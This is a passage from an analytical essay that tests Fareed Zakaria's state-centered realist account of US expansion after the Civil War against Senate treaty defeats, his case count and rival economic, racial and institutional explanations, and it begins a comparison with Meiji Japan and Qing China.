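Zakaria's date has better support in domestic affairs. Congress passed the Tenure of Office Act in March 1867, over Johnson's veto, to stop presidents from dismissing officials without the Senate's permission, and Johnson's breach of it led to his impeachment. Congress softened the act in April 1869. That December, according to the Office of the Historian, Grant asked for its total repeal in his first annual message, but Congress did not repeal it until 1887, after a dispute with Cleveland. The repeal is good evidence of growing presidential authority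 because it is independent of any annexation. But ten years later, McKinley still could not get a Hawaiian treaty through the Senate.

In January 1902, Roosevelt's government signed a new treaty to buy all three of the Danish islands for $5 million. The Senate approved it within a month, according to the St. Croix Landmarks Society, but this time Denmark's upper house refused. The two-thirds rule was the same as in 1868 and Roosevelt met no serious resistance, so the change was in what senators wanted.

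One can describe this as a gain in decision authority, since nobody in Washington blocked the president. But a liberal theorist would say that public and business opinion had changed, and that the Senate had changed with it. The Dominican customs arrangement is the clearest case of a president acting without the Senate's agreement, but it came seven years after the war with Spain, so it can't explain the expansion of 1898.

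### Blocked, deterred or unwilling

In the table, "president" includes the secretary of state where he was the one pressing for the project.

| Project that failed | Did the president want it? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, late 1860s | Yes | Seward expected Congress to refuse |
| Danish islands, 1867–69 | Yes | A Senate committee |
| Danish islands, after March 1869 | No | Grant did not pursue it |
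| Santo Domingo, 1870 | Yes | The Senate, ten votes short |
| War over the *Virginius*, 1873 | No | A settlement with Spain |
| Canal treaty with Nicaragua, 1884–85 | Arthur did, Cleveland did not | The Senate, by 32 to 23, then withdrawal |
| Hawaii, March 1893 | No | Cleveland withdrew the treaty |
| Hawaii, 1897 to early 1898 | Yes | The Senate, about 14 votes short |
| Danish islands, 1902 | Yes | Denmark's upper house |

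Zakaria's best evidence comes from the cases where the president wanted a project and Congress stopped it. When a president does nothing abroad, it is hard to tell whether he lacked the wish, the opportunity or the means. When he succeeds, he must have had all three, and classical realism explains the success as well as state-centered realism does. Grant had a willing partner and a full treasury, and he lobbied senators for months, but he fell ten votes short. A theorist who says Americans had no interest in expansion has to explain why their president tried so hard, and a defensive realist has to explain why he tried at all when no great power was threatening the country.

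The evidence is in some ways narrower than Zakaria needs. It shows that presidents lacked the means to expand, but not that the country wanted expansion, and the senators who voted against Santo Domingo may have represented their voters better than Grant did. There are also few clear cases, and two of them fall within five years of the end of the Civil War. The Nicaraguan treaty came in the 1880s, when the country was already rich, and the Hawaiian one failed after the date when Zakaria thinks the balance had shifted toward the president. Cleveland's withdrawals don't fit the theory, because he could have pressed ahead and chose not to.

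A list of defeats probably understates how much Congress restrained presidents, because some projects never reached it. Seward's decision about Cuba is one example. Rasmussen quotes another from the diary of Gideon Welles, the secretary of the navy. In March 1866 Seward proposed to the cabinet that the United States offer $10 million for the Danish islands, and Welles wrote that he doubted Congress would pay $3 million. That July Seward offered $5 million. Army officers had advised a similar figure, so fear of Congress may not have been the only reason for the lower offer, but Welles recorded his doubt at the time, so it was not an excuse made after the plan failed.

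## Fifty-four opportunities to expand: what Zakaria's count shows

Zakaria lists every opportunity the United States had to expand that he finds between 1865 and 1908, including those that led to no expansion. He tries to avoid choosing only cases that suit the theory, as a historian might by listing only the projects that Congress blocked. For each case, he records what the United States did and asks whether state-centered realism or defensive realism explains it better.

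### How the count works

The Foundation for Economic Education's review gives the results for both periods.

| Period | Opportunities | Expansion | No expansion | Share ending in expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1865–1889 | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| 1889–1908 | 32 | 25 | 7 | 78% |
| Both | 54 | 31 | 23 | 57% |

In the introduction to the Princeton University Press edition of his book, Zakaria says the years before 1890 contain many cases in which central decision-makers "noticed and considered clear opportunities" and rejected them. He defines expansion broadly, as an activist foreign policy that can include opening more legations or joining in great-power diplomacy. His cases therefore differ greatly in size, and include the purchase of Alaska and the start of the new navy. The places he considers include Canada and Iceland, according to Princeton University Press.

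Sabet reports that, for the earlier period, Zakaria finds state-centered realism the better explanation in 15 cases and defensive realism in 2, with 5 too vague to decide. Both theories predict restraint when a weak state faces no serious threat, so Zakaria cannot score the cases on outcomes alone. He has to judge why leaders held back, in particular whether they felt safe or could not get at the country's resources. The score therefore depends on his readings of 22 episodes, and another historian could read some of them differently. Sabet notes that Zakaria at one point blames a postwar depression for dampening American interest in Cuba, an explanation that belongs to neither theory.

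Zakaria's count may also treat failed attempts as non-expansions, although he writes that his theories explain "the attempt at expansion, not its success". Grant tried to annex Santo Domingo. Johnson signed a treaty for the Danish islands and Arthur signed one for a Nicaraguan canal, but the Senate never approved either treaty. If all three projects are on the list as non-expansions, counting attempts would raise the early figure from 6 of 22 to 9 of 22, or 41 percent. The gap between the periods would narrow but not disappear.

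### What the gap between the periods can establish

The count is better evidence than a list of annexations because it includes the opportunities that the United States passed up. If the 31 expansions had fallen at random among the 54 cases, six or fewer would have landed in the earlier period about one time in 4,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, provided that the cases were separate decisions.

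Many of the cases were not independent. Several of the later expansions came from the same war with Spain, and in the earlier period Senator Sumner helped defeat both the Danish and Santo Domingo treaties. If only one case in three gives independent information, the comparison shrinks to roughly 2 of 7 against 8 of 11, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eleven.

Opportunities also came nearly twice as often in the later period, since Zakaria finds 22 in the first 24 years and 32 in the next 19. State power may have caused some of that increase, because a government with a modern fleet gets offers and openings that others do not. Some of it came from events abroad, such as the new Cuban revolt of 1895 and the growing foreign pressure on China. The count also depends on how seriously leaders had to consider an idea before it was included. Seward's State Department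 published a report on the resources of Iceland and Greenland in 1868, but no treaty followed. If the early list contains more unlikely prospects of this kind than the later one, its success rate will be lower regardless of the government's strength.

Zakaria chose 1889, the year Benjamin Harrison took office, as the dividing year, already knowing when American expansion had picked up. His account of the state doesn't point clearly to that year. Ryan, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, says Zakaria dates the shift of power towards the executive from the mid-1880s, while a passage Rose quotes says the executive could bypass or coerce Congress "by the mid-1890s". If the dividing year were 1895, any expansion under Harrison would fall in the weak-state period and count against the theory. A fair choice of year would be based only on the growth of the government.

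Even with the right year, a comparison of two periods cannot isolate one cause. The United States was also richer in the later period, Europeans were competing harder for colonies, and the Civil War was further in the past. Zakaria addresses two possible rival explanations, ideology and economic depression. He argues that Seward was as much an expansionist as McKinley or Theodore Roosevelt, so ideology cannot explain why they succeeded where he failed. He also notes that there were depressions in both the 1870s and the 1890s. These are useful controls, though Seward's views are weak evidence of what the senators he needed believed.

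Zakaria's treatment of the Civil War is less convincing. He writes that it "left only slight impressions on the American state". Sabet replies that the war forged a national identity and transformed the South's way of life, and that a young nation might well need a generation to absorb this before it looked abroad. Both accounts fit a United States that was passive in the 1870s and active in the 1890s, so the change gives no reason to prefer Zakaria's.

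### Gordon's objection

Gordon, in The Mises Review, calls Zakaria's table for 1865–1889 "worthless". Zakaria counts both decisions to expand and decisions not to expand as confirmations of his theory, so Gordon argues that it "will always come out right".

Counting both can be legitimate. If someone claims that a pond freezes after a week of hard frost, ice after a cold week supports the claim, and so does open water after a mild one. But the temperature has to be measured independently of the ice. If the ice is the only sign that the week was cold, the claim can never fail, so the observations are no evidence for it.

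A simple rule shows how Zakaria's theory could pass a test that it could also fail. Suppose the state was weak before 1889 and strong afterwards. The theory then predicts no expansion in the earlier period and expansion in the later one. These predictions are right in 16 earlier cases and 25 later ones, or 41 of 54 (76 percent), and wrong in 13. A constant prediction of expansion would be right in only 31. The rule's score also depends on the dividing year, which is awkward to choose.

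Zakaria's own scoring is more flexible. If Gordon describes the table correctly, some of the 15 confirmations are decisions to expand made while the state was supposedly weak, so Zakaria must have judged that state power was sufficient, or rising, in those cases. That judgement is sound only if he had evidence for it other than the expansion itself. He might have had such evidence for the new navy. Sabet reports that Zakaria describes financial constraints loosening by the early 1880s, after which Congress was more willing to spend. The Treasury's accounts confirm the large surpluses, and this evidence is independent of the naval expansion. But the same surpluses should have encouraged expansion elsewhere in the 1880s, and there was very little.

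Gordon's claim that the theory always comes out right goes too far, because Zakaria counted only 15 of the 22 cases in its favor. That is some evidence that he scored the cases honestly, but it doesn't show that another scorer with the same documents would have counted the same 15.

Zakaria makes a similar complaint about historians who blame hard times for both the restraint of the 1870s and the expansion of the 1890s. He asks how central a factor can be if it can explain opposite results. Sabet answers that the same cause may have different effects in different circumstances. That is true, but the historians would have to say beforehand which circumstances matter, just as Zakaria has to say beforehand when the state was strong.

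### France in Mexico and Britain in Venezuela

Zakaria's case against defensive realism depends heavily on his claim that the United States usually drew back when it faced a real threat, and Beisner disputes two of his examples.

France joined Britain and Spain in a debt-collecting expedition to Mexico and stayed on when its partners left in 1862. Its troops took Mexico City the next year, and Napoleon III installed an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, as emperor in 1864. The United States was fighting the Civil War and did little more than protest. When that war ended in 1865, General Grant sent some 50,000 men to Texas and wanted to drive the French out. Seward preferred to press Napoleon through diplomacy, and in February 1866 he asked for a withdrawal date. Napoleon announced a phased withdrawal that April, and the last French soldiers sailed in March 1867. Mexican forces captured Maximilian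 and shot him in June.

Seward had avoided a war and got what he wanted within two years. Mexican resistance, the cost of the occupation and the rise of Prussia also helped to push the French out, but it is hard to call a policy a retreat when it ended with a European army leaving the continent. In 1865 Seward could still draw on the largest army the government had ever raised, so a defender of state-centered realism could argue that this was expansion by a state that was briefly strong.

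The Venezuelan crisis grew out of an old dispute over the border with British Guiana. In July 1895 President Cleveland's secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain submit the dispute to arbitration and declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused. In December Cleveland asked Congress to pay for a commission to determine the border and said the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. Congress agreed within days. Britain, which was soon also quarrelling with Germany over South Africa, accepted arbitration in principle and signed a treaty with Venezuela in February 1897.

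This was arguably a partial retreat. Olney agreed to protect settlements that either side had held for fifty years, and in 1899 the tribunal gave Britain most of the disputed land. But Britain had conceded the point Olney cared about most, that the United States could insist on a say in the matter.

If Zakaria counted both episodes as non-expansions and a second scorer, following Beisner, counted them as expansions of influence, the early figure would rise to 7 of 22 (32 percent) and the later one to 26 of 32 (81 percent). The gap between the periods would be almost as wide as before. The argument against defensive realism would be affected much more, because the United States had few direct confrontations with great powers in these years. Reclassifying two of them would weaken the claim that it "usually" drew back. Zakaria's total does not show this effect because it gives every case the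 same weight.

Cleveland is a particularly good case for the defensive realists. He withdrew the treaty to annex Hawaii when no power was threatening the United States, and two years later he risked a quarrel with Britain, which had the strongest navy in the world, over Venezuela's border. The defensive realists would still have to show that this border affected American security.

### Influence without territory

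Beisner complains that Zakaria treats territory as the ultimate measure of influence, and this criticism is also relevant to the count. Zakaria's broad definition of expansion should admit other gains, though the list is not purely territorial, since it includes the naval programme. Beisner adds that the years from 1865 to 1896 are an anomaly if measured by annexation. They are, but annexation is also the measure that makes those years look least active.

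Seward measured national power by foreign trade. In *Imperium*, Anderson quotes him telling Americans to seek "the commerce of the world", because the nation that sold most to foreigners would be the great power of the earth. By that standard the 1870s were an active decade, since American merchandise exports roughly doubled. The government also made gains that added no territory, such as the Hawaiian sugar treaty of 1875 and, in 1882, the first treaty that any Western country signed with Korea. Adding five gains of this kind to the early list would raise its rate from 6 of 22 to 11 of 27, or 41 percent. The later list would gain some as well, so the gap would probably shrink but not disappear.

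The trade figures are a more serious problem for Zakaria's theory than the arithmetic. Farmers and merchants sold most of those exports without much help from Washington, so a country's influence through trade may grow with its national power even while its state is weak. If so, the classical realists were partly right about the 1870s, and the theory applies mainly to expansion that a government has to pay for or vote on.

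### Scoring the state year by year

A better test would score state power for each year from 1865 to 1908 without using evidence from foreign policy. Measures of extraction could include federal revenue as a share of output and the number of civilian officials, leaving out the army and navy. Measures of decision authority could include vetoes that Congress overrode, the share of posts filled by examination, and the president's legal power to dismiss officials. Legro and Moravcsik ask for a similarly independent measure in another realist theory, Joseph Grieco's, which explains failures of cooperation by how much states mind their partners gaining more than they do. They know of no attempt to measure that sensitivity apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

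The person scoring state power should finish before anyone lists the opportunities to expand. Someone else would then set a minimum standard for an opportunity, such as a written proposal to the cabinet, and record for each one the level of foreign threat, whether the president tried to expand, and whether he succeeded. The theory would pass this test if expansion tended to come a year or two after state power rose, even after accounting for economic growth.

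Measures of the American government's strength disagree, so Zakaria's theory might not easily pass a test against them. Revenue as a share of output peaked around 1870, the number of officials rose steadily with no obvious jump in 1889, and the president's power to dismiss officials increased in 1887. Anyone scoring state power would have to decide how to weight these measures before knowing which combination best fits the record of expansion.

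The period is also short, at forty-four years, and both the economy and the federal workforce grew through most of it. The most informative years are therefore those when the government's strength and the country's wealth moved in opposite directions. In 1867, for example, Congress cut back the president's authority while the economy was growing. Congress passed the Tenure of Office Act over Johnson's veto, and about five weeks later, in April, the Senate approved the purchase of Alaska.

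## Expansion under a weak state, restraint under a strong one

The cases that fit Zakaria's theory worst come from outside the years he studied. From 1845 to 1848 the United States added about 1.2 million square miles under a federal government much smaller than the one that acquired almost nothing in the 1880s. In the 1930s the government grew faster than in any earlier period of peace, while the country gave up protectorates and promised independence to its largest colony.

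Official counts of revenue and troops give a rough idea of the contrast. The shares of output are estimates.

| Year | Federal receipts | Share of output | Soldiers in the army | Conduct abroad around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | $30 million | about 1.5% | 8,500 | Annexed Texas, then took half of Mexico |
| 1885 | $324 million | about 2.7% | 27,000 | Acquired almost nothing |
| 1900 | $567 million | about 2.6% | 102,000 | Fought to keep the Philippines |
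| 1935 | $3.6 billion | about 5% | 139,000 | Withdrew from Caribbean protectorates |

### Texas and the war with Mexico

Congress and the outgoing president, John Tyler, annexed Texas by joint resolution days before James K. Polk took office in March 1845. Texas had wanted to join the United States since it broke away from Mexico in 1836. In an exchange that Goddard (2021) introduces in *Roundtable 12-5 on The Picky Eagle*, Bartholomew Sparrow doubts that Congress would have used a joint resolution to avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty if the Texans had been hostile or indifferent.

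In his inaugural address Polk said that the world had "nothing to fear from military ambition in our Government". His navy secretary, George Bancroft, later said that Polk privately intended to settle the Oregon boundary and acquire California. Polk's party had claimed all of the Oregon country, which Britain also claimed, and in June 1846 he settled for the part south of the 49th parallel. In late 1845 he sent an envoy to offer Mexico up to $25 million, nearly a year's federal revenue, for California and New Mexico, but the Mexican government would not receive him. Polk then ordered troops into a strip of land on the Rio Grande that both countries claimed. When Mexican cavalry attacked an American patrol there in April 1846, he told Congress that war already existed.

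Congress agreed within two days, voted $10 million and authorised 50,000 volunteers. The army grew from 8,500 men in 1845 to about 45,000 in 1847, and it took Mexico City that September. In the treaty of February 1848, Mexico gave up the land from Texas to the Pacific, and the United States paid $15 million and took over some debts that Mexico owed to American citizens.

The Foundation for Economic Education's reviewer cites Polk as the clearest evidence against Zakaria, because Polk was strongly expansionist and presided over a far weaker national government than Cleveland did. *When Johnny Comes Marching Home…from the Bank* (Commonplace, 2008), by the historian Max Edling, describes how Polk was also interested in acquiring Yucatán and was ready to pay Spain $100 million for Cuba. That was more than three years of federal revenue, while the $7.5 million that Seward offered for the Danish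 islands in 1867 was less than a week's.

### Whether weak neighbours made expansion cheap

Zakaria could reply that Polk was able to expand with a weak state because his neighbours were weaker still. Polk's conduct gives this some support, since he compromised with Britain over Oregon but fought Mexico.

Edling's account of Mexico's weakness helps the theory. Mexico was not hopelessly poor, and between 1840 and 1844 its tax revenue was only slightly below the US government's. But the Mexican government had run a deficit every year since 1826. It defaulted on its London loans within about three years, which shut it out of foreign credit, and then borrowed at home at ruinous interest rates. Its lenders took customs receipts, mines and the mint as security, so each loan reduced the revenue available to repay the next. The government saved money by holding back pay, and unpaid officers joined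 coups. Once the war began, it suspended its debt payments again and raised money through forced loans and requisitions. The two governments therefore had similar revenue but very different power to fight, much as Zakaria's distinction between national and state power would lead one to expect.

But the United States still had weak neighbours after 1865. The Dominican Republic was weaker than Mexico and its president wanted annexation, while Spain needed ten years to suppress the revolt in Cuba. Even against a weak Mexico, about 13,000 Americans died in the war of 1846, mostly from disease. If Mexico's weakness explains why Polk expanded, the Dominican Republic's weakness should have made expansion even easier for Grant.

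### Whether the early government could raise money

In a second reply, Edling challenges the assumption that the early federal government was weak. In *A Hercules in the Cradle*, he argues that its ability to tax and borrow was critical to fighting wars and gaining territory. He rejects the romantic idea that frontiersmen won the continent unaided, and points out that the government acquired it by annexation, diplomacy, purchase and war, including wars against Native American nations.

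The method went back to Alexander Hamilton, the first secretary of the treasury. In the 1790s Congress took over much of what the states had borrowed during the War of Independence, merged it with the federal debt and converted the total into long-term bonds. It used customs duties to pay the interest. Because the Treasury paid on time, investors would lend again in the next emergency. Between emergencies, the Treasury slowly paid down the principal. This arrangement needed little taxation in an ordinary year, so Polk could raise far more than his annual revenue suggests.

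How much he borrowed is uncertain. Edling puts the war loans at more than $80 million, about three times the yearly tax revenue. Cummings (2014), a study devoted to the subject, counts three loans totalling $49 million. The national debt rose by about $47 million between 1846 and 1849, which fits the smaller figure. Edling's figure may include short-term notes that the Treasury issued more than once. Even $49 million was over a year and a half of revenue. Financial History (2024) reports that the Treasury floated the loans without disturbing the money market.

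Since extraction includes borrowing, Edling's evidence is consistent with the modest claim that a government needs means to expand, but it makes Zakaria's main case harder to explain. If a state's strength is measured by what it can raise in an emergency, the Civil War, in which the federal government borrowed more than $2 billion, showed that it was far stronger than in 1846. By this measure, state power rose between 1848 and 1865, and expansion then fell off. Like Novak, who finds a strong American state in its courts and local governments, Edling finds strength where Zakaria gives it little weight.

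The explanation then has to rest on decision authority, but Polk worked under the same two-thirds rule that defeated Grant. In 1846, however, his party controlled both houses, and the army was already on the Rio Grande when he asked for war. In January 1848 a House with an opposition majority voted 85 to 81 that he had begun the war "unnecessarily and unconstitutionally". Two months later the Senate nevertheless approved the peace treaty by 38 to 14, since rejecting it would have prolonged the war. A president's authority could evidently rise and fall within three years, through elections and troop movements, while the institutions stayed the same. Zakaria's account of a state that slowly strengthened with industrialisation doesn't capture such swings.

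### The 1930s

Zakaria's concession about the 1930s, which Ryan reported in Times Higher Education, applies to more than the failure to confront Germany and Japan. The United States also gave up influence abroad while its government was growing fast. Federal spending rose from about 3 percent of output in 1930 to about 10 percent in 1939, and the government's civilian workforce grew from some 600,000 in 1933 to 950,000. During the same years the United States withdrew its marines from Haiti, where they had been since 1915, and gave up its treaty right to intervene in Cuba. In 1934 Congress promised the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition.

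Zakaria might answer that Roosevelt was powerful only at home. In 1935 Congress required an embargo on arms to all countries at war, although the administration had wanted to choose which side to penalise, and further neutrality laws followed. That is a fair description of Roosevelt's difficulties over Europe, but it doesn't fit the Caribbean, where he withdrew willingly. The answer also weakens Zakaria's theory, because the best evidence that presidents were gaining authority before 1898 comes from domestic matters such as the power to dismiss officials. If authority at home and abroad could move in opposite directions under Roosevelt, domestic evidence from the 1880s supports conclusions about foreign policy less strongly than the theory needs.

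Leaders' perceptions do not support the state-power explanation either. Output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and leaders may well have felt that the country was poor. But in that case they were responding to national power, as classical realists would expect, while state power was rising.

Beisner goes further and doubts that the theory can explain changes between one president and the next. He thinks that from Hoover to Roosevelt, and again from Carter to Reagan, the president's attitude to an active foreign policy went from "something like indifference to urgency". The Hoover and Roosevelt example is weaker than it looks. Hoover had already begun to withdraw American troops from Latin America, and Roosevelt's urgency dates mostly from the late 1930s, when Germany and Japan had become dangerous, so a defensive realist can explain the change.

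Carter and Reagan make a better example. Carter wanted to free American policy from an "inordinate fear of communism", while Reagan set out to harass the Soviet Union. Federal revenue fell from roughly 18.5 percent of output in 1980 to 17 percent in 1986, while military spending rose from about 5 to 6 percent, with borrowing making up much of the difference. Carter had himself toughened his policy after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, so some of the change was a response to events abroad. With revenue falling, very little of it could have come from a stronger American state. Zakaria could reply that his theory covers decades rather than presidential terms, but a presidential term also began in 1889, the year he uses as his dividing line.

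### Exports, tariffs and battleships

What Americans wanted from the rest of the world may explain such changes if the strength of the state can't. Walter LaFeber, a historian of the Wisconsin School, argued in *The New Empire* (1963) that industrial growth had produced more goods than Americans could buy, and that the depression of 1893 persuaded businessmen and officials to look for customers overseas. In his account, Hawaii and the Philippines mattered as stopping places on the way to Asian markets. He treated the quarrel over colonies after 1898 as a disagreement about tactics among people who all wanted those markets.

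The timing fits the economic explanation only loosely. Irwin's *Protectionism Entrenched, 1890–1912* dates the first US trade surplus in manufactured goods to around 1900. The government had begun building battleships ten years earlier, so any economic motive for the fleet must have come from expected exports. Such expectations can drive policy, but people disagreed about them. In 1899 John P. Young argued in the magazine *Forum* that the Chinese had neither the money nor the wish to buy Western manufactures. The historian James Field later called the Wisconsin School's account "too rational" in its chain of causes and "too unitary" in its picture of what the public wanted.

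Investment explains the timing no better. In December 1896 Cleveland told Congress that Americans had between $30 million and $50 million invested in Cuba, where the war was destroying property, but he kept the United States out of the war. The same investments were at stake under McKinley, who went to war sixteen months after Cleveland's message.

In *Protectionist Empire* (2017), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham offers a more exact economic explanation, which begins with the high tariff. He argues that a government that shut out foreign manufactures had little to offer the industrial countries of Europe in a trade bargain. It therefore looked for customers in Latin America and East Asia, which would not send competing manufactures in return, and sought exclusive agreements or one-sided concessions from these regions. This policy made cooperation with other great powers harder and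 relations with them more hostile. In *The imperialism of economic nationalism, 1890–1913* (2015), the historian Marc-William Palen also connects the empire with Republican protectionists who had begun to look beyond the home market, and rejects the older view that a drive for free trade lay behind it.

Fordham's *The Domestic Politics of World Power* (2018), an analysis of House votes on the battleships of 1890–91, finds that the divisions industrialisation had created strongly influenced who supported the ships, mainly through interests in trade policy. The protectionist coalition was based in the industrial Northeast and Midwest, where fifteen states from Maine to Minnesota had 214 of the 223 electoral votes needed to win the presidency in 1892.

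This part of the economic explanation accounts for some of the state power Zakaria describes. Congress paid for the ships because a coalition with an interest in the tariff wanted them, so later presidents owed their navy partly to that coalition. The explanation also suggests another reason 1889 mattered, since the Republicans took control of the presidency and both houses of Congress that year, which they had hardly managed since 1875. Party control also explains why Cleveland, a Democrat, withdrew the Hawaiian treaty in 1893.

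Party control was not enough either. Grant's Republicans had an overwhelming majority in the Senate in 1870, but many of them voted against annexing Santo Domingo. The executive branch also lacked a foreign aid programme. Fordham cites research by Colin Moore showing that it sometimes worked through private banks instead, though the banks proved a poor substitute for colonial control. Roosevelt's plan for the Dominican customs, which deposited the creditors' share in New York, fits this pattern.

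### Race and the fear of new voters

In *The Picky Eagle* (2020), the political scientist Richard Maass argues that the United States stopped annexing territory as it became a great power because its leaders feared the domestic consequences. Americans expected annexed land to become states whose people voted. New voters might weaken a leader's party or region, and white politicians thought that adding people they regarded as racially or culturally inferior would make the country worse. Leaders therefore preferred thinly populated land that white settlers would soon fill.

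The end of the war with Mexico is the strongest case for the argument. With an American army in the capital, the government could have demanded far more than it did, and some politicians wanted the whole country. The *Louisville Democrat* approved of the boundary because it gave the United States the valuable land "without taking the people". A successful president had money, an army and a beaten opponent, but the limit was whom Americans were willing to include in their republic. Sectional interest also limited expansion. Southerners wanted Cuba as a slave state in the 1850s, but Congress would not fund Polk, Pierce and Buchanan's attempts to get it.

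Maass tests his theory on 23 opportunities for annexation between 1774 and 1898, and compares it with the theory that states annex territory whenever the benefits exceed the military cost. Joseph Parent, a reviewer in the roundtable, reports that this profit theory gets 13 cases right, while Maass's gets all 23 right and has the better evidence in 15. Parent thinks Maass explains the cases better than Zakaria does, "but not that well", and says that a theory that never misses is closer to theology.

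Dale Copeland makes a more specific criticism. Maass's theory includes both the profits that attract leaders and the domestic costs that deter them, so a scholar who already knows the outcome can choose which one mattered more. Copeland's example is Hawaii, which Congress annexed in 1898 even though it had some 103,000 inhabitants who were not white and only about 6,700 who were. He suspects that fear of Japanese expansion and a new interest in East Asia outweighed the racial objections.

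Maass replies that a contested decision is not a random one, and that supporters of annexation persuaded Congress that Hawaii's population would change. Senator George Hoar called Native Hawaiians "a perishing people" and expected new labour laws to drive out the 46,000 East Asian workers. In a forum published by the Cato Institute (2020), Maass added that American businessmen already controlled enough of Hawaii's government for politicians to think they could Americanise the islands. By contrast, nobody expected Cuba's 1.6 million people to give way to settlers. Sparrow thinks that sympathy for Cuban independence did more than racism to prevent annexation there. Maass replies that Congress could have annexed the island once Spain had gone, but this overlooks Congress's public promise not to.

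Maass's theory competes directly with Zakaria's as an explanation of the years when the United States expanded little. By 1853 the country had already taken most of the thinly populated land within easy reach, and what remained nearby was tropical, populous or British. Senators who rejected Santo Domingo on racial grounds did so by choice, and a president with more authority would have faced the same opinion among voters. Maass's theory also fits the different outcomes of the Alaska and Danish treaties.

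Maass's theory explains much less about the change in 1898. Racism was as common then as in 1870, so it cannot by itself explain the change. The United States took the Philippines, with some seven million people, without any intention of making them a state. Maass counts this as imperialism rather than annexation, so his theory explains the form of rule but not why Americans now wanted colonies. Sparrow adds that they soon stopped wanting them partly because of the Philippine war of 1899–1902, in which about 16,000 Filipino fighters, 4,000 Americans and a far larger number of civilians died.

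### Divided powers after 1898

Zakaria believes that the executive had gained the upper hand over Congress by the mid-1890s. In *Power and Restraint* (2015), Meiser examines 34 cases between 1898 and 1941 and finds that Congress, voters and sometimes presidents repeatedly restrained expansion. In an earlier paper on 1904 to 1912, Meiser (2010) argues that the separation of powers and an electoral system based on local districts limited the first drive for empire, then helped to reverse part of it.

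The size of the American empire partly supports him. LibreTexts' *Liberal Theory and American Imperialism* puts colonial territory in 1913 at 310,000 square kilometres for the United States, 2.36 million for Belgium, 2.94 million for Germany and 32.86 million for Britain. The American figure is almost entirely the Philippines and Puerto Rico. It excludes Alaska, which is about five times as large, and everything the United States had taken on the continent. Still, it shows that the country with the world's largest economy took few colonies after its government had supposedly become strong enough to take more.

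A strong president can also restrain intervention abroad, as events in Mexico suggest. In 1914 Woodrow Wilson sent troops to occupy Veracruz after a dispute over arrested sailors. Senior officers and his chief diplomatic adviser in Mexico urged him to go on to the capital, but he refused and withdrew the troops within months. In 1919, after Mexico's new constitution had put foreign oil and mining property in doubt, a coalition in Congress, with allies in the executive branch, pressed for intervention while Wilson lay ill after a stroke. Meiser's *Theory in Action* (E-International Relations) describes how Wilson recovered enough to stop them. He considered foreign policy the president's business and disliked imperialism.

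So in 1919 a president with more authority over Congress kept the United States out of Mexico. Decision authority lets a president do what he wants, and Wilson wanted to stay out. He was not consistent, since he also occupied Haiti and the Dominican Republic and sent an expedition into northern Mexico in 1916. But his inconsistency is a problem for Meiser too, who has to explain why the same institutions and liberal norms stopped some interventions and allowed others.

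Meiser's explanation mostly adds to Zakaria's, because both hold that Congress restrained expansion. They disagree about when that restraint ended. The evidence after 1898 favours Meiser on colonies and Zakaria on smaller commitments like the Dominican customs arrangement. LaFeber, in an article on the Constitution and foreign policy, would put the decisive change later than either. He writes that Americans still debated constitutional limits carefully in 1898–1900, but that by the Second World War Congress, the courts and especially the executive were ignoring warnings about them.

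### What is left for state power

A government can expand without a large professional executive, as Polk's did, but it must be able to raise men and money. How much it needs depends on where it is going. One-year volunteers, paid for with loans, could march into northern Mexico. Reaching Manila required modern ships, which took years to build. Congress had authorised all six warships in Dewey's squadron between 1883 and 1888, and the old wooden fleet of 1873 could hardly have done what they did. The naval laws of the 1880s were therefore among the causes of the empire of 1898.

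State power is clearly not sufficient for expansion, since Franklin Roosevelt's much larger government withdrew from places that smaller governments had occupied. Predicting what a strong government will do also requires knowing what its leaders and voters want.

The strength of the American state had some influence on when the country expanded. Presidents wanted overseas bases in the 1860s and got them in the 1890s, partly because the later government had a navy and somewhat more control over its own officials. Republican majorities and a war with Spain mattered at least as much to the timing. The strength of the state seems to explain how far from home the United States could act better than it explains when it chose to act.

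## State power in Japan, China, Russia and the early Cold War

Zakaria's premises are about states in general, so his theory should also explain the behavior of countries other than the United States. Political scientists have used state power to explain the conduct of Qing China, Meiji Japan, Mao's China and Putin's Russia, and to reinterpret American policy in the early Cold War. Most of these studies are about how a country responded to a threat, whereas Zakaria asks why a country expands its influence.

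### Expansion and balancing

A state balances when it tries to counter a rival's power, either internally, by building up its own forces or copying the methods of stronger armies, or externally, by finding allies. Balancing differs from expansion, which need not involve a rival. Switzerland mobilised more than 400,000 men in 1939 but claimed no territory, while King Leopold II of Belgium acquired the Congo in 1885 without countering a rival.

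A study of balancing can support only part of Zakaria's argument. If a threatened government fails to arm because it can't raise taxes or recruits, that is evidence that leaders can use only the resources they can extract. It isn't evidence that states want more influence as their means grow, because a threatened government already has a reason to use whatever it has. Nor does it count against defensive realism, since defensive realists also expect threatened states to arm.

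Taliaferro's 2006 article presents a model of balancing in which a country's vulnerability to attack gives it a reason to adapt, and state power affects whether it copies the leading powers, invents something of its own or carries on as before. He illustrates the argument with six great powers over three centuries, including Japan and China.

### Japan and China under similar pressure

In the middle of the nineteenth century, Western navies forced both China and Japan to open their ports. *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (Taliaferro, 2012) contrasts their responses. The Qing dynasty could not mobilise enough resources to defend China, and it lost the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60. Provincial leaders then tried to reform the army and build an arms industry, but China's relative decline continued. An American squadron reached Japan in 1853, and fifteen years later a group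 of samurai overthrew the ruling shogunate in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. The new government spent the next twenty years copying European military, political and technological practices. In 1894–95 Japan defeated China, which ceded Taiwan and paid a large indemnity.

In 1850 China looked like the stronger state. According to Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, the Qing emperor ruled through a central bureaucracy, while the shogun directly governed only 15 percent of Japan and could not tax the rest. Japan then became more centralized and China less so.

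| | Qing China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Government around 1850 | Central bureaucracy, chosen by examination | Some 260 domains with their own armies and taxes |
| Taxes | Provinces gained control of new transit taxes in the 1850s | National land tax in the early 1870s |
| Soldiers | Provincial leaders raised armies against the Taiping rebels | National conscription from 1873 |
| First railway | Opened in 1876, dismantled in 1877 | Opened in 1872 |

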